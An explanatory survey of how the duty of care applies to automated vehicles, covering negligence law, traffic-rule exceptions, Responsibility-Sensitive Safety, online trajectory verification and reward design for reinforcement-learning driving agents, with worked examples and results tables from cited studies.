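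Koopman and Widen (2023), in *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety*, apply this test to each crash separately because fleet averages can hide a harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automated cars cut a city's road deaths from 100 to 50 a year, while deaths among child pedestrians rise from 5 to 10. The overall figure would improve, but each of the ten children's deaths would still be examined under a case-by-case test, and the prospect of paying for them would give the manufacturer a reason to find the cause.

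As with Waymo's comparison with an attentive human, the result depends largely on whether the "similar circumstances" include the approach or begin only when the child becomes visible. Including the approach fits negligence law better, because juries already consider whether a driver should have slowed down before a hazard appeared.

Comparing software to a human driver can also set too low a standard. An automated car's laser sensors might detect a pedestrian at night well before any person could see her. If the car didn't brake until she entered the headlights, it would still have driven no worse than an attentive human. Under the 2023 proposal, a manufacturer is not liable for the car's performance if the car matches the precautions of a reasonable human driver. But in addition to negligence rules, Koopman and Widen want automated vehicles to meet industry standards, reduce overall risk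 and avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people.

Blame is harder to assign when a car switches between software and a human driver. The draft statute sets a period after a handover during which the human cannot be at fault, so that a manufacturer cannot pass control to the driver a second before a crash and then blame the driver for it.

British law already separates compensation from blame to some extent. Under a 2018 Act, the victim of a crash involving a car that was driving itself can recover from the car's insurer without proving negligence, according to *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), by the law firm Anthony Gold. The firm doubts that the Act covers robotaxis with a safety driver, since it applies only when nobody needs to monitor the vehicle.

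### When the lawful act is the more dangerous one

The duty of care can require more than the specific rules do, and it can also conflict with them. Drivers sometimes have reason to break the speed limit or the ban on driving on the pavement. Reed and colleagues examine both rules, drawing on responses to a consultation by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales.

One reason to speed is to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrives. Suppose a car at the 60 mph limit is passing a lorry doing 50 mph and must gain another 20 metres before it can pull in. An oncoming car, also at 60 mph, is 200 metres away. At a steady 60 mph, the overtaking car needs 4.5 seconds to finish, but the two cars would cover a combined 240 metres in that time, so they collide head-on. If the overtaking car exceeds the limit by speeding up to 70 mph over two seconds, it needs only about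 2.7 seconds and 155 metres, and can pull in before the oncoming car reaches it.

Some respondents rejected this reasoning, saying that a driver who needs to speed should not have started to overtake, or should abandon the attempt. In the example, braking and dropping back behind the lorry might also work. Others feared that any tolerance above the limit would become the new limit. Even respondents who accepted exceptions did not want automated cars to go much faster than the limit.

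Most respondents thought that avoiding a collision could justify mounting the pavement as a last resort. A small majority accepted it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third accepted it to keep traffic moving. British law already gives a defence to a driver who leaves the road to save a life.

A stop that the rules permit, or even require, can surprise the driver behind. Reed and colleagues cite a finding that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind, probably in part because of where and when they stopped at junctions. The figure doesn't show how many of those stops the rules required.

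American law has two ways to excuse a driver who breaks a rule for safety. Under section 15 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts*, a violation is not negligence if compliance would have carried a greater risk of physical harm. In a criminal case, the driver can plead necessity. Florida's version, as D'Amato and colleagues describe it, requires that the danger was real and imminent, the driver did not cause it intentionally, no reasonable alternative existed, and the harm avoided outweighed the harm done.

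They turn this into principles for software. The car must meet its duty of care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one person to protect another. It may break a traffic rule to avoid an imminent collision or make it less severe, but only if no lawful action would avoid the collision, obeying would cause greater harm, and the manoeuvre breaches no duty to anyone else.

Suppose a cyclist falls in front of an automated car on a road with a solid centre line.

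| Situation | What the principles imply |
|---|---|
| Braking is enough to avoid him | brake and stay in the lane |
| Braking is not enough, and the opposite lane is visibly clear | cross the line |
| Braking is not enough, and a car is coming the other way | brake in the lane, even if the car hits the cyclist |
| Braking is not enough, and a lorry hides the opposite lane | brake in the lane, since crossing blind could itself be negligent |

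Courts have already accepted some manoeuvres like the one in the second row. D'Amato and colleagues cite a Texas decision that a driver commits no offence by prudently leaving the lane to some degree to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist. They conclude that engineers need to translate existing principles and that no new law is needed.

Reed and colleagues disagree, arguing that nobody can list every situation in advance and that governments should define an "ethical goal function", a mathematical statement of what the car should achieve, with safety as its main aim. The two proposals differ most when every option puts somebody at risk. Suppose a car can avoid a near-certain collision with the cyclist only by mounting a pavement where it has a 1 in 100 chance of injuring a pedestrian. A car using a goal function could weigh the two risks and choose the pavement. The principles of D'Amato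 and colleagues would forbid this if the risk breached the car's duty to the pedestrian.

They defend the stricter approach partly on moral grounds, because a person should be able to expect that a car will not sacrifice her to reduce total harm, and partly because software cannot reliably predict how severe a collision several seconds ahead will be. To simplify the weighing of harms, they treat any collision as harm, regardless of its severity. Taken literally, this rule forbids the car to scrape an occupied vehicle in the next lane even to avoid killing the cyclist. And because almost any manoeuvre carries some risk to somebody, engineers still have to decide how much risk amounts to a breach.

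### Hindsight and missing numbers

A standard of reasonable care is a weak guide for programming a car because juries apply it with hindsight. A jury judges the driving after a child has run out from behind a van, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The engineer had to choose a speed for passing every van, when nearly all vans have nobody hidden behind them.

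To limit hindsight bias, the law judges the driver on what she could have known. The British definition of careless driving takes into account circumstances the driver could be expected to be aware of and any she actually knew about. Jurors may still find it hard to forget the injured child. Automated cars offer better evidence than a human driver's memory because they record their speed, position and braking. A court could show experts the recording up to the moment before the child appeared and ask what speed they would have chosen. It could also examine how the same software had passed the previous thousand vans. These methods would reduce hindsight bias but not eliminate it, because the experts would know that something had led to a trial.

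It is harder to answer the complaint that reasonable care gives engineers no number. One attempt is a formula from a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

For a single harm, P × L is the risk as defined earlier. Slowing from 25 to 17 mph along 40 metres beside a van adds about 1.7 seconds to a driver's trip. At the invented rates used earlier, a child runs out in 1 of every 1,000 passes of an ice-cream van and 1 of every 50,000 passes of an ordinary van. If the child always appears 8 metres ahead, drivers who slow down beside ice-cream vans would together lose about 28 minutes for each child they avoid hitting at 21 mph, and those who slow down beside ordinary vans would lose about 23 hours.

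The first delay is clearly justified, and the second probably is too. But the calculation requires a probability that nobody has measured for most streets, and courts don't publish how many lost hours are worth accepting to prevent one child's injury. Juries usually hear an instruction closer to California's, which contains no formula.

Regulators have chosen to describe good driving instead of setting a numerical target. The Department for Transport has for now rejected a target such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early fleets will be too small to provide enough data and the right benchmark varies between roads. Collision figures also arrive only after the decision to authorise a vehicle, whereas examiners can observe its behaviour earlier. The Dutch vehicle authority, for instance, is considering defining a careful and competent driver as someone good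 enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

This approach makes the standard testable before anyone is hurt, but much still depends on the examiner's judgment. techUK supports the use of behaviours and asks for further guidance on what they mean. Lawyers who represent injured people want firmer wording. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, Clinch and Chamberlayne object that being "considerate around" vulnerable road users sounds weaker than the careful and competent standard itself.

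Court decisions slowly add some detail about what the duty of care requires. D'Amato and colleagues note that few traffic violations reach an appeal court, and that a ruling in one American state does not bind another. They suggest that engineers express the duty of care as minimum safety margins around other road users, similar to the distances in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

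## Can the duty of care be written as formal rules?

Part of the duty of care can be written as formal rules. Engineers have written formulas for keeping a safe distance and have proved that vehicles never collide if all of them follow the formulas. Judgments about what other people might do, such as whether a child could be standing behind a parked van, are much harder to formalize. In existing models, these judgments depend on numbers that somebody has to choose, and that choice settles much of what a court would discuss under "reasonable care".

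The main attempt is Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, describe it as a formal interpretation of the duty of care. A driver who prepared for the worst that every other road user could physically do would never leave the car park. Human drivers therefore make reasonable assumptions about each other, and RSS expresses a set of such assumptions in mathematics. It consists of five rules:

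1. Don't hit a car from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give you, not something you take.
4. Take care where you can't see well.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

None of these gives a speed or a distance, so the definitions behind them have to supply most of the detail. Some of the resulting requirements are stricter than a traffic code's specific rules. For example, a green light gives a car priority over traffic facing a red one, but under RSS the car must still brake for a vehicle stuck in the junction if there is room to stop.

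All five rules concern other road users, so they do not cover a flooded road or a fallen wire, although designers can assume weaker braking for ice or rain.

### The safe following distance

Suppose two cars are travelling in the same lane at 20 metres per second (45 mph) and the one in front suddenly brakes. The car behind needs some time to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating when the braking starts. The gap must still be long enough for it to stop without hitting the car in front.

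The follower travels at speed v and the car in front at speed u. In this example, the follower's response time is ρ = 0.5 seconds, and its highest acceleration during that time is a = 2 m/s². The follower can be relied on to brake at b = 4 m/s² or more, and the car in front is expected to brake at no more than B = 8 m/s².

| Step | Term | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The follower keeps moving during the response time | v × ρ | 10 m |
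| It covers extra ground because it is accelerating | ½ × a × ρ² | 0.25 m |
| It brakes to a stop, now from 21 m/s | (v + a × ρ)² / (2b) | 55.1 m |
| The car in front also moves forward while it brakes | − u² / (2B) | −25 m |
| Safe distance | sum of the four terms | 40.4 m |

If the sum is negative because the car in front is much faster, the safe distance is zero. The German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres, gives a similar distance of 36 metres at this speed.

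This formula can supply the distance D in the temporal-logic rule from the first section. RSS also specifies how the follower must respond when the gap becomes too short. During the half-second response time, it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². It must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again.

Cars in neighbouring lanes also need a safe sideways distance, which RSS calculates in much the same way. RSS treats a situation as dangerous only if the sideways and lengthwise distances are both too short, and the required response depends on which became too short last. A car that drifts towards its neighbour must stop drifting, and a car that closes in on one ahead must brake.

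### From no collisions to no blame

The proof that the follower never hits the car ahead goes step by step through time. The follower starts with a safe gap. When the gap first starts to fall below the safe minimum, it is still just long enough for the worst case, so the required response prevents contact. Either the gap becomes safe again or the follower stops, and it may not set off until the gap is safe. The same argument applies each time this happens during the trip.

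Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this argument to several lanes and conclude that no collisions can occur if every road user complies. They say the result also holds when views are blocked, but their short proof covers only views blocked by another road user, not by a wall or a fence.

Not all road users will comply. A car surrounded by others in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if they all steer into it. The theorem still implies that if a compliant car collides with someone in plain view, the other party must have broken an RSS rule. RSS accordingly defines the responsible party as the one who failed to respond as required. Full compliance by the Waymo taxi on Venice Boulevard would not have prevented the injuries its riders reported.

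When something blocks the view, even the guarantee about blame can fail. Suppose a car follows another at 20 m/s with a gap of 41 metres, just over the safe distance. The car in front swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, which the follower only then sees, 41 metres ahead. If the follower cannot swerve, responds after half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², it hits the stationary vehicle at about 28 mph. The follower complied with RSS, because RSS allowed it to assume that the car in front was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The swerving driver broke the rules but took no part in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that no one is clearly responsible in such a case.

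*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, describes deciding who is liable as one of the model's first proposed uses. Manufacturers would benefit from a clear limit to their liability. But American courts treat compliance with a statute only as evidence of care, and would have little reason to give a company's model more weight.

Hasuo also notes that a mathematical proof can establish that the required response prevents a collision under the stated assumptions. Only an informal argument supports the claim that this response satisfies the five rules, because the rules have no formal meaning. For the same reason, no proof can establish that RSS captures the duty of care. That depends on whether people, and eventually courts, find its assumptions reasonable.

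### Limited visibility and avoidable crashes

*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) studies RSS using formal logic but sets aside the rules on limited visibility and avoidable crashes as "too vague for formalization". The wording of these rules is vague, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also define both mathematically. Those definitions are precise only because they add assumptions about other people.

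The definition for avoidable crashes applies when another road user fails to respond as required. The car predicts that this road user will keep accelerating or braking as before, and looks for a manoeuvre that avoids the collision, ends in a safe state and respects the car's duties to everyone else. If one exists, the car must take it. On a plain reading, the shuttle in Las Vegas would have had to reverse away from the truck if the road behind it was clear. But the prediction is crude, because a driver drifting out of her lane may notice and steer back, perhaps into the space the car has just moved to.

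When visibility is limited, the car must allow for a road user in every hidden spot, moving at any speed within set limits. Without these limits, the car could never pull out past a building onto a main road, because somebody could always be approaching fast enough to hit it. The limits may depend on the place, who has priority and other conditions.

For a child behind a parked car, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the driver assume that a hidden pedestrian will not run out. A car designed on this assumption may pass the van at the 25 mph limit. If the designer assumes instead that a child could appear 8 metres ahead, the highest safe speed is about 17 mph, as calculated earlier. Both designers could present their cars as following RSS. A designer could also set stricter values near a school at drop-off time, but RSS doesn't specify them.

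Pedestrians in plain view raise the same problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider someone standing on a residential road who responds within half a second and can accelerate and brake at 2 m/s². She moves 25 cm during the response time and another 25 cm while stopping, so a car has to stay only 50 cm away. The calculation relies on her noticing the car and stopping. An adult probably would, but a child chasing a ball might keep running. On roads with a pavement, their rules even allow a car to assume that people on the pavement will not suddenly run into the road.

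The German code, by contrast, requires drivers to rule out endangering children. RSS could come closer to this standard if designers assumed that children have a longer response time or do not stop at all. The car would then slow down for many children who were never going to move.

### What a logic of obligation reveals

Temporal logic can express the rule that a car never hits another from behind, but it has no good way to express what the car ought to do after breaking a rule. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, can do this. In one of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's examples, a car behind a slower one ought to stay in its lane, because overtaking risks a head-on collision. If it pulls out anyway, it then has an obligation to return to its lane within two time steps.

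The two researchers applied this logic to the RSS rules and found that the first rule, taken literally, sometimes requires something impossible. A car that must ensure it hits nobody from behind still has that duty when a collision has become unavoidable through no fault of its own. They propose a weaker duty, under which the car must not bring about a collision that it could have avoided. This duty no longer applies once the crash can't be prevented.

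The weaker version is easier to build into a controller, but it leaves out how the car got into the dangerous situation. A car going too fast to stop for a hidden child still satisfies this version from the moment she appears. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave the cause of the danger for test engineers to investigate separately, while Germany's ideal-driver test takes the cause into account.

One natural formalization of the right-of-way rule also has an odd consequence. Under it, a car may proceed only if everyone else has given way. If the car slides into a junction on a wet road, it cannot avoid proceeding, so the logic implies that it has a duty to make everyone else give way, which it has no means of doing. The researchers' corrected version gives the whole group of drivers a duty to let someone go first, and forbids each car to proceed until its turn.

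Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's most serious criticism concerns crashes between other people. A car using RSS checks its distance to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit. This makes the calculation fast and prevents contradictory commands, such as having to accelerate away from one car and brake for another. But it also makes the car responsible only for its own collisions. A driver who repeatedly brakes for no reason may cause a crash between cars behind her. They show that, in their logic, failing to avoid contributing to such a crash is equivalent to contributing to it, and conclude that RSS permits this.

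The criticism is weaker if the drivers behind also follow RSS, because each would then have enough room to stop. On real roads many would not follow it, and a duty of reasonable care includes allowing for that.

### What the parameters decide

The safe distance in the example was 40.4 metres, but it changes considerably with the assumptions. Each row below changes one value and keeps the others the same.

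| Assumption | Safe distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 40.4 m |
| The follower responds in 1 second instead of 0.5 | 56.5 m |
| The follower can brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 22.0 m |
| The car in front can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45.4 m |
| The car in front can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

Longer gaps protect against more kinds of behaviour, but they reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. With cars 4.5 metres long, one lane carries about 1,600 cars an hour at gaps of 40.4 metres and about 2,700 at gaps of 22 metres. A large gap may also tempt other drivers to cut in, and the car must then slow down to open another.

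The values also determine who is to blame. If a driver brakes harder than the assumed maximum and the car behind hits her, she is responsible under RSS, even if she braked for a child. Setting the maximum at the hardest braking that any car on the road can achieve would avoid this result, but everyone would have to leave longer gaps.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values, since these specify what drivers may assume about each other. If companies set them instead, they could choose values that suit them, and two cars from different makers might each rely on the other to leave more room. The researchers would allow different values for people and for software, which usually responds faster.

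Hasuo reports that supporters have promoted RSS in several standardization efforts, most notably for IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions that safety models make about the foreseeable behaviour of other road users. Written assumptions let a regulator or a court see what a manufacturer considered foreseeable. An agreed format cannot settle whether those assumptions should include a child running out from a line of cars outside a school, because that remains a question about reasonable care.

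Another obstacle is that engineers have to formulate and prove the rules separately for each kind of scenario, such as following, cutting in or crossing. Hasuo considers a complete set of rules a distant goal. In the meantime, he recommends using RSS as a supervisor. A complex planner drives the car as long as a safety condition holds. When the condition is about to fail, a simpler controller takes over and carries out the required response. In scenarios that no rule covers yet, the planner drives without this protection.

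### Checking every lawful movement

Another approach starts from traffic rules and checks each planned trajectory while the car is driving. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) call its goal legal safety. A vehicle is legally safe if it never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

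*An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles with Safety Guarantees*, by three of the same researchers (Pek, Koschi and Althoff), explains the method. Their program calculates every place that each road user could lawfully reach at each future moment, whereas most planners predict one likely path for each road user. It assumes, for example, that vehicles don't reverse in a lane or enter one meant for oncoming traffic. If a road user breaks one of these assumptions, the program drops that assumption for them and predicts a wider range of movements.

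The program then takes the first part of the planner's intended trajectory and attaches a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving onto an empty shoulder. It approves the combination only if the car stays clear of every place that others could reach. It also allows for measurement errors and small deviations from the planned path.

While the car drives the approved first part, the program looks for a new fallback that begins further along. If it finds one, the car continues; otherwise, the car carries out the last approved fallback, which is still safe because the earlier check covered everything other road users could lawfully have done in the meantime. A computer failure need not be dangerous either, since the car can retrieve the stored manoeuvre from a separate memory.

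Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested their technique on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic, and the car carried out only safe trajectories. This was true even when they paired the technique with a planner that did not account for other road users. This was a demanding test because such a planner would drive into a pedestrian in its path, and only the technique's check prevented it. The researchers conclude that the technique could drastically reduce the number of accidents.

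The result is weaker evidence about accidents on real roads, because "safe" here means safe under the assumptions, and recorded road users normally cannot react to what the software does. The check also cannot help much against sudden violations. It would have treated the opposite lane on Venice Boulevard as closed to the oncoming car until that car crossed the line, and by then no safe fallback may have existed.

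As with RSS, the result depends on the values assumed. Pek, Koschi and Althoff limited the acceleration of pedestrians to 0.6 m/s² in their demonstrations. A pedestrian who starts from rest and accelerates at that rate covers 1.2 metres in two seconds. At 2 m/s², the value in the RSS example, she would cover 4 metres. A trajectory that passes 3 metres from her starting point after two seconds is therefore acceptable under the first assumption and dangerous under the second.

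The method needs far more computing than a distance formula. Pek wrote that existing online checks were too slow for planners that revise their trajectory 20 or more times a second, and that many provided no alternative when they rejected a plan. Researchers also limit how far ahead they predict, because the area that other road users could reach grows quickly and can fill the whole road after several seconds.

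### Safety without standstill

A car that never moves is perfectly safe in traffic where everyone else obeys the rules, so proving that the rules are safe does little to show that they are usable. RSS was designed with this in mind. It is meant to let cars drive assertively, rather than wait for a gap so large that nobody in the next lane has to slow down. But *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) points out that RSS doesn't guarantee that everyone makes progress.

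Cai and colleagues designed a set of rules for which they could prove both. Their cars move on a grid of streets in discrete time steps. No car may take an action that leaves itself or another car unable to brake to a stop without hitting anyone. If all cars can stop safely at the start, they always can, so they never collide.

The rules set an order of priority to keep traffic moving. Cars further along the road choose their actions before those behind them. When a lane change would conflict with another car's plan, the car that has gone the most time steps without moving forward has priority, and identity numbers break ties. This ensures that every car eventually gets a turn. The Chinese regulation described earlier has no such tiebreaker, so four cars that arrive at a junction together can all be required to wait.

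The guarantee of progress holds only in sparse traffic. The entire network must have at least two fewer cars than its smallest loop of road has grid squares outside the junctions. If that loop has 20 such squares, the network can hold at most 18 cars. With more, cars could fill the loop, and each would wait for the one ahead. Cai and colleagues call this limit conservative. They simulated denser traffic 100 times on each of three maps, for 250 time steps, and saw no collisions or deadlocks. On the straight road, an average of 77% of the cars reached their destination by the end, compared with 36% and 43% on the two city grids. Some of the others had probably entered the map too late to finish.

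These cars obey a common protocol designed for them, not a traffic code. They always know each other's intentions and communicate without errors. Every junction has traffic lights, and there are no pedestrians or cyclists. The proof shows that formal rules can be both safe and usable when everyone follows the same ones, but it does not cover streets shared with children and human drivers.

### Using RSS to search for crashes

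RSS can also test whether a simulated crash was the car's fault. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) uses it to improve a search for failures. In the simulation, a car approaches a crossing while a second program controls the pedestrian and adds errors to the car's sensors. Reinforcement learning trains this second program, not the car, with a reward that is highest when the program causes a collision through likely events.

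The original search mostly found crashes from which engineers could learn little, such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a passing car. Corso and colleagues therefore used RSS to classify the car's behaviour at each time step as proper or improper. They counted a collision as a success for the search only if the share of improper steps exceeded a threshold.

They trained the search with and without this condition and sampled 1,000 runs from each version. Without it, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With it, every collision included some improper behaviour, and in most of them the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. One collision exposed a failure that an engineer would want to know about, in which sensor errors kept the car from stopping at all for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

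The same condition discards every collision in which the car behaved properly. Corso and colleagues describe a case where the car brakes hard to miss a pedestrian, but the two still collide at the car's front corner. RSS classifies the car's behaviour as proper at every step. A better driver might have approached the crossing more slowly, but the filter would not detect this, because it classifies behaviour as improper only when a collision is imminent and the car fails to respond as required.

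Corso and colleagues also used only the parts of RSS that deal with distances ahead and to the side, leaving out the duty to avoid an avoidable crash. When the pedestrian walks into the car's side, the car counts as blameless because it isn't moving sideways. The full model might have required it to steer away or brake harder.

The threshold can also hide short mistakes. If a car responds half a second late in a ten-second run, only 5% of its steps are improper, although the delay may have caused the crash. The RSS parameters also affect which failures the search finds, so Corso and colleagues warn that companies should choose them carefully. To study collisions that compliance does not prevent, an engineer could reverse the condition and keep only the crashes that this filter discards.

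## What does an agent learn from a reward built on rules, and what does a risk term change?

A reward built only on rules gives an agent no reason to choose the safer of two lawful trajectories. If two cars pass an ice-cream van in a 25 mph zone, one at 17 mph and the other at 25 mph, both obey every specific rule and earn the same reward. But if a child runs out 8 metres ahead, only the slower car can stop in time.

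The proof is short. Let rᵢ(x) be 1 if trajectory x satisfies rule i and 0 if it does not, and let the reward be any function of these values:

R(x) = f( r₁(x), r₂(x), …, rₙ(x) )

If x and y both satisfy every rule, then

R(x) = f(1, 1, …, 1) = R(y)

The risk of the two trajectories does not enter the calculation. Designers usually add a reward for progress, G, with some positive weight w. The faster trajectory y then earns more than x by

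w × ( G(y) − G(x) )

This is positive however small w is, so the agent learns to pass the van at 25 mph. Rewarding the agent for each metre travelled doesn't change the result. The faster and slower cars eventually cover the same distance, but training normally gives later rewards less weight, so the faster car still gets more reward.

The argument assumes that a collision does not reduce the agent's reward. In practice, a crash usually ends the training episode, so the agent misses the reward for any further progress. This gives it some reason to avoid crashes, but the loss is the same whether a crash scrapes a bumper or kills a child.

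### Three possible repairs

One fix is to reward the margin by which a trajectory satisfies each rule (its robustness). The slower car then gets a higher reward, but it would get the same reward on an empty road. A designer can weight margin against progress so that 17 mph is the best speed, but the car will then drive at 17 mph on every clear street with a 25 mph limit. If the weighting favours 25 mph, the car will also pass the van at 25 mph. Changing the weight therefore cannot make the car slow down only where a child may be hidden.

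Some designs use margins only to grade violations. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) trains a planner on rules that measure how far a trajectory is over the speed limit or inside a required safety distance. The penalty rises smoothly with the size of the violation and stays close to zero once the trajectory satisfies the rule, so compliant trajectories again score almost equally. The method also divides each rule's penalty by its typical size during training, which keeps rules with numerically large penalties from dominating but does not reflect how much harm each violation does.

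Another repair, which does work in principle, is to add "no collision" to the rules. If the penalty for each collision is proportional to its severity, the average penalty over a very large number of runs is probability times severity, which is risk. But the agent learns only from the collisions it has. At the invented rate used earlier, a child runs out in 1 of every 50,000 passes of an ordinary van, so an agent that makes 10,000 passes in training has an 82% chance of never encountering a child running out. Designers can make this happen more often in the simulation, but the agent's caution then depends on the rate they choose.

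The agent also receives the penalty at impact, though its mistake may have been the speed it chose several seconds earlier. And the collision penalty can be too small relative to the rest of the reward. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose path is blocked by a stationary obstacle. If the agent loses 1 point for each second it waits and 50 for a collision (invented figures), it scores higher by driving into the obstacle than by waiting more than 50 seconds.

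A third fix is to add a rule of due care, such as "keep the risk to others reasonable". To score compliance with this rule, the training program has to estimate the risk. If the designer has such an estimate, they can put it directly into the reward, and the rule adds little. Otherwise, they must substitute something a computer can check, such as a lower speed limit on wet roads. That is another specific rule, so actions that comply with it can again earn equal reward even when their risks differ.

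Designers can also make the reward for progress depend on the situation. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) trains a simulated motorway driver with temporal-logic formulas that encourage it to avoid collisions, go fast and prefer the right lane. A reward machine, a small diagram of states, determines which behaviour is rewarded at each moment. High speed need not be rewarded when another car is dangerously close, which removes part of the incentive to hurry. But the agent observes only the positions and speeds of the four nearest vehicles ahead, so a reward based on those observations cannot depend on whether someone is hidden behind a van.

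### What rule feedback taught one model

Dagda and colleagues tested a rule-based reward as a substitute for due care. The reward combines their numerical version of the Highway Code's advice on speed with checks on following distance and giving way. Their model takes a camera image and an instruction and produces throttle and steering commands. It first learned from about 20,000 images to imitate an automated driver in the CARLA simulator, and then trained on the reward.

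On about 3,600 test images, the model passed 97.6% of checks after rule training, up from 92.9%. It improved most where imitation had failed. On icy roads, the imitating model passed the speed check only 43.6% of the time, because the driver it copied drove too fast for ice. After rule training, it passed every time. The best rule-trained version also always began to slow down when it had to give way, which the imitating model never did. Following distance improved only slightly.

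These gains show that a reward can teach rules that the demonstrations break, but they are weaker evidence about collisions. The model proposed actions for recorded images, and a program projected the car's movement only a short time ahead, so no test continued until the car crashed or stopped safely. The test for giving way also checked only whether the car had begun to slow, so a car that braked too late to stop could pass.

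Dagda and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that each rule in the reward mainly teaches the behaviour it describes. Leaving the giving-way rule out of the reward raised violations of that rule from 0% to 6.1%, but leaving out the speed rule also raised them to 5.4%, and leaving out the distance rule raised them to 4.4%. One possible reason is that all three rules mostly reward braking.

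A car can obey a traffic sign and still crash or leave the road afterward. Smirnova and colleagues trained a planner on rule-abiding examples and ran it through 5,800 simulated episodes. It obeyed the traffic sign in 96.6% of them, but in 1,430 (24.7%) it obeyed the sign and still failed to complete the route, for reasons that included collisions and leaving the road. Compliance was lowest, at about 81%, for crossings and roundabouts, where the car has to respond to other people as well as to the sign.

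### Why an agent may learn to stand still

A parked car breaks almost no rules and hits nobody. If progress counts for little, an agent can therefore do well by not moving.

Suppose an agent gains 10 points for arriving, loses 50 for a collision and gets nothing for standing still. If an untrained agent crashes in 30% of its trips and arrives in the rest, it averages 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8 points per trip, so it scores better by standing still. Driving scores better only if the agent crashes in fewer than 1 trip in 6, but an agent that stands still gets no practice that could lower its crash rate.

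*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports an agent that did this. Its reward had rare, all-or-nothing penalties, and its collision rate during training was a seemingly good 0.083. But the agent was almost stationary, completed hardly any routes and had very many collisions per kilometre. The fastest agent in the comparison averaged 25 km/h and had a collision rate of 0.293. A collision rate is therefore hard to interpret without the distance driven.

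Designers usually respond by rewarding movement more or by penalizing idleness. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a moderate reward for a correct stop, such as one at a red light, an equal penalty for an unnecessary stop, and a much larger penalty for a collision. The researchers found these values by trial and error. Penalizing unnecessary stops brings back the problem of deciding what is necessary, since a careful driver may slow to a crawl beside a line of parked cars in case someone emerges, even if nobody does.

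Abouelazm and colleagues give progress a high weight because with a low one the agent might never move. They also apply no penalty when they end a run for taking too long, so that waiting for a gap in traffic reduces the agent's reward less.

### A risk term at junctions without signals

Abouelazm and colleagues compared three rewards for a car driving through junctions without traffic lights in CARLA. The car had a camera and a laser scanner. Its software repeatedly chose a target speed and a position in the lane, and a conventional planner turned these into a trajectory. The researchers trained the software at seven junctions and tested it at three others, with traffic at 50%, 75% and 100% of the maximum the scenario allowed.

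The first reward covered traffic rules and progress. The car lost 1 point whenever it broke a rule, such as the speed limit, and gained up to 1 point at each step for distance covered. The second reward added lower-weighted terms for comfort and driving style, which meant staying near the lane centre and near a desired speed of 4 metres per second. The third added a risk term. All three also included a large reward for arriving and large penalties for leaving the road and for colliding. The collision penalty was twice as large at top speed as at a near-standstill.

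The risk term has two parts. One penalizes the car for coming within fixed clearances of another vehicle or an obstacle. The other depends on movement, and uses worst-case distances adapted from RSS for obstacles and for vehicles traveling in the same or opposite directions. For vehicles on crossing paths, it uses the time to collision, which is how long they would take to meet if both accelerated towards each other. The penalty is zero at 7 seconds or more, about 0.54 at 2 seconds, and 1 at 0.7 seconds or less. If several vehicles are nearby, only the most dangerous one counts.

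| Share of test runs | Traffic | Rules and progress | Plus style and comfort | Plus risk term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 50% | 42.5% | 35.5% | 19.6% |
| Collision | 75% | 55.6% | 53.9% | 30.5% |
| Collision | 100% | 61.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% |
| Left the road | 50% | 23.2% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| Left the road | 75% | 17.7% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| Left the road | 100% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| Reached the goal | 50% | 34.2% | 64.0% | 73.1% |
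| Reached the goal | 75% | 26.6% | 45.5% | 60.6% |
| Reached the goal | 100% | 21.2% | 36.3% | 48.4% |

The risk term reduced collisions at every traffic density. On average, collisions fell from 50.7% of runs with the second reward to 29.6% with the risk term. The abstract gives this as a 21% reduction, but that is the difference in percentage points, and the relative reduction is about 42%. The car with the risk term was the fastest of the three in light traffic and only slightly slower than the car with the second reward in heavy traffic, so it did not avoid collisions by standing still.

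The first two rewards already penalized collisions, so the improvement probably came from when the agent was penalized. The agent with the risk term lost points whenever it got too close to another vehicle, even in runs that ended without a collision, so it had far more chances to learn.

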